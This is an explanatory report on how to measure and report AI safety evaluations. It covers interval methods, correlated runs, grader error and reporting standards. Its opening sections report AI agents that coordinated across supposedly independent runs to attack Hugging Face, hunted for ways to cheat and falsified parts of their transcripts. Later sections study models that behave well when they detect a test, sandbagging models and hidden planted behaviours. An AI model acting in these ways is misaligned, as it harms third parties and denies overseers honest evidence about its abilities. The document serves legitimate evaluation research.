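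The specification also had gaps. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope, and Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no intended solution within scope. The conditions were also difficult to establish afterwards. Anthropic's first search for affected runs covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

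The second incident undermined the independence of the runs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each meant to work alone on a cybersecurity benchmark, had communicated through a shared service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

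Morris and colleagues advise researchers who run parts of a simulation in parallel to use separate streams of random numbers, which keeps the datasets independent by design. Agents, however, can influence one another during an evaluation, so their results may be correlated. If 1,200 runs form one group and their results have a correlation of only 0.05, they carry about as much information as 20 independent runs. A wider confidence interval wouldn't fully solve the problem, because METR found that the agents reached milestones together that they couldn't have reached alone. A success rate from such runs partly measures what the group can do, but the report would present it as one agent's ability.

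Faults elsewhere in the test contributed, since the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had usually been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined also contained small falsifications by the agents, so even a saved transcript may misrepresent a run.

A report should say how the evaluator checked each stated condition. She can try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before the test starts, and record network traffic with software that the agent can't alter. She can list every service that parallel runs share, and repeat some runs one at a time to see whether the results change. She can also confirm that each task has a solution. These checks would have exposed an open connection, but they can miss a channel that nobody thought to look for, such as a shared service for installing software.

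### What no specification can repair

A system that behaves well whenever it sees any sign of a test will pass the test, however carefully the evaluator describes it. Souly and colleagues found no sabotage of safety research in the four models they examined. They caution, however, that a model might attempt sabotage only when highly confident of escaping detection, or might wait for some other trigger. Repeating the same test won't reveal such a model.

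Evidence from outside the test can help. Li and colleagues cite studies in which researchers changed models' safety-relevant behaviour by altering the internal activity associated with recognising a test. An evaluator with access to a model's weights could do this and repeat her test, though the intervention might have other effects. Monitoring real use after release measures ρ_use directly, but it comes too late to prevent the first harm. Forecasts from past conversations don't solve this problem for rare failures, because a simulated deployment of one million conversations would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

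## How can the accuracy of an evaluation method itself be measured?

An evaluator can measure the accuracy of her procedure by running it many times on cases where she already knows the right answer. ADEMP applies directly because, as in any simulation study, someone has set the true answer, and the evaluation procedure is the method being tested. She can simulate test results from a harm rate she has chosen, which is easy to repeat thousands of times but tests only the statistical analysis. Alternatively, she can run the evaluation on a real AI system that someone has trained or instructed to misbehave. This also tests the tasks and the grader, but such systems are expensive to build, so most studies have few of them.

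### Simulated test results

Bowyer and colleagues wanted to know which confidence intervals are reliable on small benchmarks. For the data-generating mechanism, they drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), 80,000 in total, and they repeated this five times. The estimand was the true accuracy. The methods were the Wald interval, the bootstrap, the Wilson interval, a Bayesian interval and the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is built directly from binomial probabilities. They calculated each interval at 100 nominal levels from 0.8 to 0.995, since a method can do well at one level and badly at another. The performance measures were coverage, its average distance from the nominal level, and interval width. The reported Monte Carlo standard error for coverage was about 0.1 percentage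 points or less.

In small samples, only the Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to the right coverage without being wider than necessary. The Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide, and the Wald and bootstrap intervals missed the true accuracy too often. If a model gets all ten questions right, the Wald interval shrinks to a single point, and so does the bootstrap interval, because every resample of those ten answers is also all correct.

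The Bayesian interval avoids this by first assuming that all rates are equally likely. After S successes and F failures, it is the middle 95% of a Beta(S + 1, F + 1) distribution, which is like adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data. With no failures in 20 runs, the Bayesian interval for the failure rate is 0.1% to 16.1%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

The design favours the Bayesian interval, because the simulation drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes, which makes its average coverage exactly right by construction. Bowyer and colleagues also tried models that were mostly very good or very bad, and found that the Bayesian interval generally did no worse than the Wald interval. Safety evaluators particularly need to know the coverage at low harm rates. With a true rate of 1% and 100 runs, the 95% Wilson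 and Bayesian intervals both have a coverage of 92.1%, because both miss the true rate when three or more runs are harmful. The Wald interval's coverage is at most 63%.

Two further experiments tested results that are not independent. In the paired case, two models answer the same questions, so a hard question tends to lower both scores. All the non-Bayesian intervals for the difference between the models had poor coverage in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval that models the pairing, or a simpler one that ignores it. In the clustered case, several questions concern the same passage of text, and a model may find one passage easier than another. The usual cluster-adjusted standard errors still gave poor coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian interval that modeled the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. However, that interval used the same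 model that had generated the data, so real clusters that follow a different pattern would be a harder test.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Clusters also arise when an evaluator runs each task several times. Suppose she runs each task m times, for n runs in total, and two runs of the same task have results with a correlation of r. If v is the variance of a single run, the average of the m runs on one task has a variance of

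(v/m) × (1 + (m − 1)r)

With independent runs it would be v/m. Dividing n by the extra factor gives the correction that Kaur applied to tasks from the same template:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With 1,000 tasks, 30 runs of each and a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, the 30,000 runs are equivalent to about 1,935 independent runs. Adding repetitions can never raise the effective sample size above the number of tasks divided by the correlation, which is 2,000 here.

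In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of 20 tasks, r was about 0.4, so the 400 runs were equivalent to about 47 independent ones. The correction applies to generalized accuracy but not benchmark accuracy, because repeated runs of a fixed task are normally independent.

### When no run is harmful

If a system has a true harm rate of p, the chance that n independent runs are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

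(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. To bound a rate at 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 runs with no harmful ones. If one run is harmful, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and she needs about 47,000 runs to reach the same 1 in 10,000. With no harmful runs, the upper end of a 95% Wilson interval is about 3.8/n, which is higher than 3/n because a two-sided interval also allows for errors in the other direction.

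Suppose a company wants to release a system only if its harm rate is below 1 in 10,000, and it tests this by requiring 30,000 runs with no harm. This rule is itself an evaluation method, and its performance can be calculated. A system with a harm rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 passes 5% of the time, one with half that rate passes 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of it passes 74% of the time. The rule therefore rarely passes a system that is over the limit, but it often rejects systems that are under it.

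Correlated runs can make the bound badly wrong. Suppose that one task in 10,000 always causes harm and the others never do, and that the evaluator runs 1,000 randomly chosen tasks 30 times each, for a total of 30,000 runs. She has a 90% chance of seeing no harm, although the true rate is 1 in 10,000. If she sees none, she can't estimate r from her results, because they are all the same. To be safe, she needs 30,000 different tasks or evidence from other tests about how harm clusters.

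### Stopping when the result looks clear

Runs are expensive, so an evaluator may want to check results as they come in and stop once the confidence interval is narrow enough. But ordinary intervals assume that she fixed the number of runs in advance. Suppose the true harm rate is 5%, and she stops as soon as she has done at least ten runs and the Wald interval is less than five percentage points wide. There is a 60% chance that the first ten runs are all harmless. The Wald interval then has zero width, so she stops and reports a harm rate of 0% with no uncertainty.

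*CELEUS* (2026) describes a method that stays valid however often the evaluator checks the results. For each candidate rate, it keeps a running score, called an e-process, that starts at 1 and tends to grow when the results contradict that rate. The score for the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the 95% interval consists of the candidate rates whose scores have stayed below 20.

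The paper tests this in a simulation with 50 batches of 1,000 trials, stopping each trial when the interval was five points wide. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed the true value in 16.1% of trials instead of the stated 5%. Cer-Eval uses the same results both to sort questions into groups and to calculate the interval, which its proof doesn't cover. The methods based on e-processes missed the true value in 2.1% to 3.0% of trials.

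CELEUS also reduces the number of labels needed by picking the questions whose results are hardest to predict and filling in the rest with a smaller model's predictions, corrected for bias. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, it typically needed 3,242 of 115,700 questions, compared with 8,144 for a basic e-process method. This reduction may not carry over to rare harms on small benchmarks. The method widens the interval to cover tasks outside the pool, by an amount that depends only on the size of the pool. With 1,000 prompts and the paper's settings, this adds 4.7 percentage points to each end, which is far too much for a harm rate near 1%.

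### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

All these calculations treat the grades as correct. Two numbers describe how often a grader is right. Sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless replies that it leaves unflagged. Suppose the true harm rate is 1%, and a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. It then flags

0.90 × 1% + 0.02 × 99% = 0.90% + 1.98% = 2.88%

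of replies, so the reported harm rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true one. More than two thirds of the flagged replies are harmless, because harmless replies are so much more common. If the evaluator knows the sensitivity and specificity, she can solve for the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.0288 − 0.02) / 0.88 = 1%

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect diagnostic tests. At low harm rates, the correction depends heavily on the specificity. If the specificity were 99%, a flagged rate of 2.88% would mean a true rate of 2.1%. If it were 97%, the formula would give −0.1%, an impossible value that would indicate a problem with the assumptions or the sample. If an evaluator estimates the specificity from 1,000 harmless replies, her estimate has a standard error of 0.44 percentage points. That alone gives the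 corrected harm rate a standard error of 0.5 points, half the value she is trying to measure.

She can avoid this problem by having people check every flagged reply. Out of 10,000 replies, the grader flags 288, and people find that 90 of them are harmful. Dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives 100 harmful replies, or 1%, so she no longer needs the specificity. The sensitivity is still hard to measure, because only ten of the 9,712 unflagged replies are harmful. Missed harm also raises the zero-event bound to 3/(0.9n) with this grader, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes about 33,000 runs. People would probably have to check at least 600 false alarms among those runs.

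Another approach, prediction-powered inference, combines a few human labels with many automatic ones without estimating the sensitivity or specificity. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, give the estimate in a form equivalent to

human average + λ × (grader's average on all replies − grader's average on the human-checked replies)

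where λ is how much weight the grader gets. Suppose people check a random 500 of 20,000 replies and find 1.0% harmful. The grader flags 4.0% of those 500 but only 2.9% of the full set. The sample therefore seems to contain more suspicious replies than usual, and the estimate should come down. With a λ of 0.31, it is 1.0% − 0.31 × 1.1%, or about 0.7%.

The best λ depends on how closely the grader's verdicts match the human labels. If their correlation is ρ, the best λ reduces the variance by a fraction ρ². At a harm rate of 1%, the grader with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity has a ρ of 0.52 and a best λ of 0.31. The variance then falls by 27%, so even a grader that is right 98% of the time saves only about a quarter of the human work when harm is this rare. Setting λ to 1 would roughly double the variance compared with using the human labels alone.

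Emmenegger and colleagues try to do better by learning from other tasks how the grader's scores relate to human judgements. Their case study asks whether language models change the substance of their answers about the 2024 US election when told about the user's politics or background. Learning from related comparisons narrowed the intervals when human labels were scarce. They also prove that this can't improve on a well-chosen λ in large samples if scores and judgements are linearly related. That is always true of a grader that only answers yes or no, because a straight line fits any two points, so the technique helps only with graders that give finer scores or more information.

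A grader may also favour some systems over others, which a single sensitivity and specificity can't capture. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine language models grade 42 or more systems on four sets of questions, using a scale from 0 to 5. With one grader, the reliability of the scores can't exceed

V_system / ( V_system + V_system×grader )

no matter how many questions there are. V_system is the variance between systems, and V_system×grader is large when graders disagree about which systems are better. Hardy and colleagues' limit for a single scaffold has the same form. The limits ranged from 0.60 to 0.79 with all nine graders in the calculation, and from 0.80 to 0.93 with only the six current ones. When the graders instead chose the better of two replies, the limit rose to 0.986, but a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first. The evaluator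 should therefore show every pair in both orders.

Anand also found a fault that could mislead anyone who measures a grader's consistency. The software that passed grading requests to the models answered 99.8% of repeated requests with a stored copy of the first answer. The graders seemed perfectly consistent until Anand noticed the duplicate response identifiers.

### Systems with planted behaviours

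Simulated results can't show whether an evaluation would detect a real system's misbehaviour. To test this, researchers build "model organisms", AI models they have deliberately given a known behaviour. Anthropic checked its test-writing tool Bloom on a small set of them.

The largest test of this kind is *AuditBench* by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026). They trained 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. The behaviours included flattering the user and favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent that wasn't told the behaviour then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. In ADEMP's terms, the training procedures are the data-generating mechanisms, the planted behaviour is the target, and the agent with its tools is the method. The performance measure is the share of investigations in which any of the agent's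 ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% when it also had the best extra tool, which used a second language model to write many varied openings of text for the model under investigation to continue. Some tools lowered the success rate. One altered the model's internal activity to make it more honest, and the rate fell to 22.3%, partly because the altered models reported faults they didn't have and the agent investigated these false reports.

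Allowing ten guesses is generous, because an auditor who knew the 14 behaviours could name ten at random and be right 71% of the time without examining any model. The success rates are therefore meaningful only for agents that don't know the list, and future agents may have read about it. The headline results also don't measure how often agents raise false alarms on models without a planted behaviour, because Sheshadri and colleagues tell the agent to look for one and every model they test has one.

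Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, measured both kinds of error. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models. Two of them sandbagged unless the input contained a secret trigger, which showed that they still had the ability. The other three were harmless, but two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as switching languages. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining internal activity. It then had another 80 hours when it could also train the models. The table shows how likely the second team thought it was that each model was a sandbagger.

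| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbags on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | harmless | 95% | 95% |

Without training the models, the team caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused all three harmless models. It wrote that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment. With training, it again caught one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly accused two of the three harmless models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer from the test restored its full performance. But the same training sometimes also improved harmless models, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, where later analysis suggested it would have worked.

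These numbers are too small to give useful rates. The 95% Wilson interval for one detection out of two is 9% to 91%, and Taylor and colleagues decline to estimate rates from a single team and so few models. The false alarms also came from models that the first team had designed to cause them, so ordinary harmless models might cause fewer. Still, the game exposed a weakness that AuditBench's scoring could not, because an auditor who suspects every model will detect every planted behaviour.

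One simple check is to run the evaluation method on a clean model. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, study a method that trains a second model to imitate a suspect model and then asks the imitator about hidden behaviours. They ran the procedure on a suspect with no planted behaviour and compared the imitator's answers with each of AuditBench's 14 behaviours. Under the most direct questioning, the imitator "confessed" at most 1.5% of the time for 12 of the behaviours. For the other two, seeking an emotional bond with the user and promoting itself, the rate reached 16.5%. Imitators of models that did have those two behaviours confessed up to 100% and 97% of the time, respectively. Most of the false confessions came from the questions, since the second model already gave some before any training. Because the rate of false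 confessions differs between behaviours, an auditor should set a separate threshold for each.

A model with a planted behaviour is best compared with a control that differs only in that behaviour. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained five such pairs. In each pair, one model misbehaved only when its instructions suggested that nobody would review its answers. Ten standard attacks, each tested with 100 replies per model, failed to distinguish the models within the pairs. Kane and colleagues then trained both models in each pair on open examples of the bad behaviour while letting only 5% of the parameters change. In all five pairs, the model with the hidden behaviour learned it more readily than its control. An auditor can use this method without knowing what triggers the behaviour, but must suspect which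 behaviour to look for. The study reports differences between groups of models and sets no threshold for flagging a single model, so it doesn't provide a false-alarm rate.

Evaluators need to check that a model clearly shows its planted behaviour before using that behaviour as the truth. If the model barely shows it, an audit that "misses" it may be right. When Kane and colleagues also tried their method on seven AuditBench models based on a smaller open model, they first filtered the candidates by how clearly each showed its behaviour compared with the original model. Planting a behaviour through instructions takes fewer resources than training, but can be less precise. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that models told to show a quirk in one context also showed it in up to 12.5% of unrelated replies, compared with at most 1% for the trained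 models.

Most of these studies test whether an auditor can find a behaviour. A company with a 3% limit needs to know whether its test measures a rate correctly, and planted behaviours could help with that too. Suppose an evaluator has two versions of an assistant with different instructions, one that always refuses to help with fraud and one that always helps. If a program sends each request to the harmful version with a probability of 4%, the combined system has a true harm rate of 4%. She can then run her whole test many times and count how often its interval contains 4% and how often it wrongly passes the system. This would test both her statistics and the grader, which would be scoring real replies. It would not test her choice of requests, because the harm rate is the same for all of them.

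### Are planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones?

AuditBench gives one reason to expect planted behaviours to be easier to find than natural ones. Training on a narrow set of examples changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a natural behaviour may be more spread out. If so, a detection rate measured on planted behaviours overstates how well an audit would work on a model that went wrong by accident.

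The way researchers plant a behaviour affects how easy it is to find. In AuditBench, the average success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. For the hardest group, nine of the 12 extra tools made the agent perform worse than it did with chat alone. The groups may also differ in how strongly they show the behaviour, which would affect the success rate too.

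Szablewski and colleagues planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small open models by seven different methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, but detection rates still varied widely. One tool, a language model trained to describe another model's internal activity, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. When new models learned the quirks by imitating the first set, the rate fell to 16.3%. The quirks were also among the hardest to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural behaviour might arise. This suggests that the usual planting methods make audits look better than they are, at least for tools that read internal activity.

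Other evidence, however, suggests that planted behaviours can be harder to detect than natural ones. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that planting a behaviour can damage a model's general abilities, which can hide the behaviour from some tools. Across 19 of the models with planted quirks, those that had kept more of their general knowledge were easier to read with the logit lens, a technique that translates a model's internal activity into words (correlation 0.76). Taylor and colleagues add that their sandbaggers may be harder to catch than natural ones because training had built the sandbagging in directly. A model that decided for itself to underperform might reveal the plan in its written reasoning.

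None of these studies makes a direct comparison, which would need natural and planted versions of the same behaviour, equally strong and in similar models. Kane and colleagues come closest because they also tried their method on natural behaviours. The open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. After training that changed only 5% of the adjustable numbers, it showed this behaviour 64% as strongly as after full training. For two control behaviours, lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs, the figure was 0%. The method therefore works on at least some natural behaviours. But Kane and colleagues could choose this one only because a large search for unusual prompts had already found it, and such a test can't include natural behaviours that every existing method misses.

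## How do existing reporting standards for AI evaluations compare with ADEMP?

Since 2025, researchers and governments have written at least six standards or guides for reporting AI evaluations. Like ADEMP, they generally cover the aim, the system under test and some measure of uncertainty. They are weaker on where the tasks came from, which quantity the score estimates, and how often the whole test gives the wrong answer. But they cover matters that ADEMP omits, such as who paid for the evaluation.

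### What a published report should contain

AI companies often describe a new model's safety tests in a document called a model report or system card. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for what these reports should disclose about benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. The group includes researchers from METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the think tank GovAI, and it consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Companies can use the criteria as a checklist, and outsiders can use them to score a report.

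The criteria cover the threat, how the test was built and graded, elicitation (the effort to bring out the model's abilities), the model's results, a baseline such as human scores, and the interpretation. A company earns one point for fully meeting a criterion and half a point for meeting a stated minimum. For example, it earns half a point for stating whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability. For the full point, it must also give the score ranges that would count as evidence, justify them, and state whether the evaluators chose them before or after the test.

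All of this has to be in the report itself, so a company gets no credit for human scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper. But it can withhold dangerous details without losing points if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that body.

One reason for these rules is that companies modify published benchmarks. OpenAI tested its o3 model on a version of ProtocolQA, a laboratory benchmark, that replaced the original multiple-choice questions with open-ended ones. OpenAI said this made the test harder and more realistic. A reader who didn't know about the change would compare the score with results from a different test.

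*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the context of an evaluation. Its template has six features: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were selected and paid, and who reviewed their work. Auditors should also state their justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout, and report what would make the results out of date, such as substantial further training of the model. Because the template applies to red-teaming and uplift studies as well as benchmarks, it refers auditors to other guidance for the technical details of each.

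### Guidance from governments

In January 2026, NIST published its draft AI 800-2, voluntary guidance on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that evaluators should document what they want to measure, how they will use the result, and whether the benchmark measures that property directly or by proxy. They should also give confidence intervals or standard errors.

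The comment period ended on 31 March, and searches up to December 2026 found no final version. NIST has since begun work on another type of evaluation, and its *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on a separate draft until 22 February 2027.

The NAAIMES guidance builds on the NIST draft and is for third-party evaluators who use existing benchmarks. It recommends defining the property of interest precisely, recording the model version, host, settings and safeguards, and checking language-model graders against human judgements on a representative sample. It excludes red-teaming, human uplift studies, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It also does not cover how to construct new tests, interpret results, or handle the special problems of testing agents. The fraud test would fall outside its scope, although many of the recommended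 practices would still be useful for that test.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a companion post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), has a wider scope. It proposes a minimum set of information for all kinds of evaluators to share: the purpose and context of the evaluation, the method, the system's settings, the limits and uncertainty of the result, and any conflicts of interest. It recommends different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies and for the system's developer.

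### Registering the plan and collecting the results

A report written after a test can hide choices that the evaluator made. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, therefore calls for documentation to start before the test. An evaluator sets her goals, designs the evaluation, writes a plan and registers it. She can revise the plan later, but has to document and justify each departure. The protocol is for all evaluators, particularly small and medium-sized teams that adapt existing models and have no established procedure. It could also supply the requirements for a contract with an outside evaluator.

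Carro and colleagues complain that recent system cards give very little information about why companies chose their benchmarks or whether they ran others and left them out. A registered plan would let readers check for missing results, as it let them see that a competitor had been dropped from the invented AINET study.

Preregistration can be easier to verify for an AI evaluation than for a simulation, because an evaluator may get access to the model only on a known date. NAAIMES describes preregistration as agreeing on the experiments and a draft report before evaluators start setting up the model to be tested. If an outside evaluator registers her plan before the developer gives her access to an unreleased model, she can't have tried several designs on it, though she could have tried them on an older model. Preregistration is a much weaker safeguard when the developer runs the evaluation,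 because the developer has the model from the beginning.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) instead collect information that is already public. They reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and derived a reporting framework that covers a test from design through publication and maintenance. Software fills in as much of each record as it can from existing databases of benchmarks, results and models. A website presents the records in separate views for researchers and policy readers.

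Each score has an exact place in a five-level hierarchy. In one example, the statement that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH refers to accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, as reported by the firm Artificial Analysis. Someone who compared it with a score on the whole of MATH would be comparing different quantities.

### The standards by ADEMP element

The table matches each of six questions based on ADEMP to the closest item in each document. It omits PREP-Eval because its structure follows the stages of a project rather than the contents of a report.

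| Question | STREAM | Audit Cards | Evaluation Cards | NIST draft | NAAIMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the aim? | Capability and threat | Goal and context of use | Goals and tested property | Intended use and tested property | Reason for testing and tested property |
| How did the tasks get into the test? | Number of tasks, and choice of any subset | Limits of data sampling | Item development and data splits | What each benchmark measures | Benchmark's coverage and data splits |
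| What is the estimand? | Capability and score thresholds | Interpretation of scores | Exact benchmark, subset and metric | Tested property | Tested property, and how to combine runs |
| What is the system's configuration? | Version, safeguards and elicitation | Model or scaffold, and type of access | Model identity, prompt and sampling settings | Settings of the test protocol | Version, host, settings, prompts and safeguards |
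| How uncertain is the result? | Uncertainty measure and number of runs | Left to guidance on each type of test | Analysis and differences between runs | Intervals or standard errors | Intervals or standard errors |
| How accurate is the evaluation? | Quality control and grader agreement | Independent review of methods | Validation of scoring, and conflicts between sources | Debugging and sensitivity analysis | Grader checked against people |

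The five standards differ in how strongly they encourage compliance. Only STREAM awards points for it. Evaluation Cards have no compulsory fields, and the government guidance is voluntary.

All five documents cover the aim well. STREAM is the most specific, and more specific than ADEMP, because it requires a company to name the type of attacker, the kind of misuse and the ability that would enable it.

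The row on tasks is much less detailed. STREAM's example of good reporting here states that the test had 48 questions with an average of six laboratory steps each, and that every run included all 48. That is clear, but it doesn't explain how the evaluators chose those questions. In the fraud test, the evaluator wrote 2,500 requests and discarded the 1,500 that an older assistant always refused. If she treats the 2,500 as the original test, STREAM requires her to explain the selection for full credit. If she discarded the requests while still building the test, she can report "1,000 requests, all used" and earn the same credit, although readers may need to multiply the harm rate by 0.4 to get the rate for all 2,500.

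### How much do evaluators report?

Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports on frontier systems, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside testers. They scored each report on the nine components of an audit card, giving 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The average score was 0.86. Four documents from Google DeepMind ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so reporting varied widely even within one company.

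All 20 reports gave at least minimal information about what the evaluators tested and how, but 13 gave none about the evaluators' access and resources, and 17 gave none about how the evaluators were selected and paid. ADEMP's headings would mostly cover what evaluators already report and miss what they most often leave out. The reviews of simulation studies suggested the same weakness.

The scores measure how thorough a report is, not how good the evaluation is. A report that disclosed and justified having no outside review would get full marks for review. The scores also come from the researchers' own reading of the reports, and are too early to show what any of the newer standards have achieved.

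Reuel and colleagues measured reporting on a much larger scale. Their database holds about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, contributed by 30 organisations. They checked whether each result was reported with a minimal set of settings needed to reproduce it, such as the temperature and the prompt template. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where both the developer and an outsider had reported a result, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings and the developers supplied none.

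Documentation of the benchmarks was sparse too. Half had entries for at most 10.7% of the fields. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported results. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Without knowing the settings, readers can't tell whether such a gap comes from the prompt, the scaffold, the host or a mistake.

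These figures cover AI benchmarks in general, so they may not describe dangerous-capability tests. An empty field can also mean that the database missed something the evaluator published. Still, an ADEMP report assembled from these records would usually omit part of the data-generating mechanism.

McCaslin and colleagues had five people score two recent company reports using a nearly final version of STREAM, to see whether the scorers reached similar conclusions. The team then clarified the criteria in response to the scorers' feedback. Consistent scoring matters because a company could otherwise dispute a low score as one reader's opinion.

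### The case that ADEMP adds something

Most of the standards require evaluators to name a property, such as "expert-level laboratory troubleshooting". An estimand is more specific because it is a defined number. ISED's post shows why the difference matters. If a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, ISED gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, which it describes as the range to expect from a different set of similar questions. That interval is for generalized accuracy. If the model always gives the same answers, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 83%. One evaluator could report the wide interval and another could report zero variation over five runs. Both would have provided a measure of uncertainty, but a reader could easily think the second test was more precise.

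A comparison between two models has its own estimand, the difference between their accuracies. ISED suggests that overlapping intervals may mean there is no statistical reason to prefer one model. This rule can miss a clear difference. Suppose one model gets 83 of 100 questions right, and another gets the same 83 right plus ten more. Their 95% Wilson intervals overlap, at 74–89% and 86–97%. But if the models were equally accurate across such questions, all ten disagreements would favour the same model in only about one in 500 tests. An evaluator who named the difference as her estimand would calculate an interval for it directly.

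ADEMP would also draw attention to how often the whole procedure gives the wrong answer. In an example answer from McCaslin and colleagues, an evaluator registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skills. If the test has 48 independent questions, a model that would get 65% of all such questions right would still score below 60% about one time in five. STREAM requires evaluators to report the number of questions, so a reader could calculate this error rate, but it doesn't require them to report the rate itself. The rate also includes only the error that comes from which questions happened to be sampled.

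Other errors are harder to see from outside. The Princeton University researchers measured how well agents predict their own success on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Some of its tasks had wrong answer keys, so an agent that was rightly confident could look overconfident. When they kept only verified tasks, this measure improved for almost every agent. Agreement between graders wouldn't reveal wrong keys, because two graders using the same key would agree. STREAM's criterion on quality control might reveal them, if the company described its checks in enough detail.

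An existing standard such as STREAM could cover this by adding three questions: which population of tasks the score describes, how evaluators added or removed tasks while building the test, and how often the procedure would clear a system that it should flag.

### The case that ADEMP adds little

Existing standards already cover most of ADEMP, often in more detail. STREAM has a criterion for the uncertainty of the result and the number of runs, neither of which has its own heading in ADEMP. It also has separate criteria for human and automatic graders, which simulation studies don't need because the true answer is known.

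ADEMP also has no heading for the threat. If a model answers 70% of a set of virology questions correctly, the importance of that result depends on whether the feared attacker is a beginner with a small budget or an expert in a government laboratory. An evaluator could specify the attacker under "aims", but she could also write only "to measure knowledge of virology".

Another omission is how much effort went into elicitation. Suppose a model scores 40% with a standard prompt and 55% after an evaluator spends two weeks improving it. A report that lists only the standard prompt describes the method completely, but readers can't tell how much ability the evaluator might have missed. STREAM requires reports to describe the elicitation and which safeguards were active. Readers need to know about the safeguards because a company that tests only the version with them can make its model look less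 dangerous than it would be if someone got past them.

NAAIMES addresses the opposite risk, that evaluators may tune the prompt to the test questions. As a starting point, it recommends using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and saving 20–30% for the final result. Scoring fewer questions makes the final result less precise. If an evaluator saves only 50 questions from a 200-question benchmark, the standard error of an 80% score doubles from 2.8 to 5.7 percentage points. With a larger benchmark, she could use a smaller share for tuning.

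ADEMP also does not cover who ran the evaluation. Statisticians who test their own methods have a conflict of interest too, as the AINET experiment shows, but a developer's conflict may involve the release of a valuable product. Audit Cards cover the evaluators' selection, pay and access, and ISED calls for evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer.

Finally, ADEMP ends with performance measures, whereas a safety evaluation often leads to a decision. Under STREAM, a company has to connect its results to an overall conclusion about the model's risk and state what evidence would prove that conclusion wrong. It also has to report notable disagreements about the results and how long people had to interpret them before release. Readers couldn't tell from the scores alone whether that was two days or a month.

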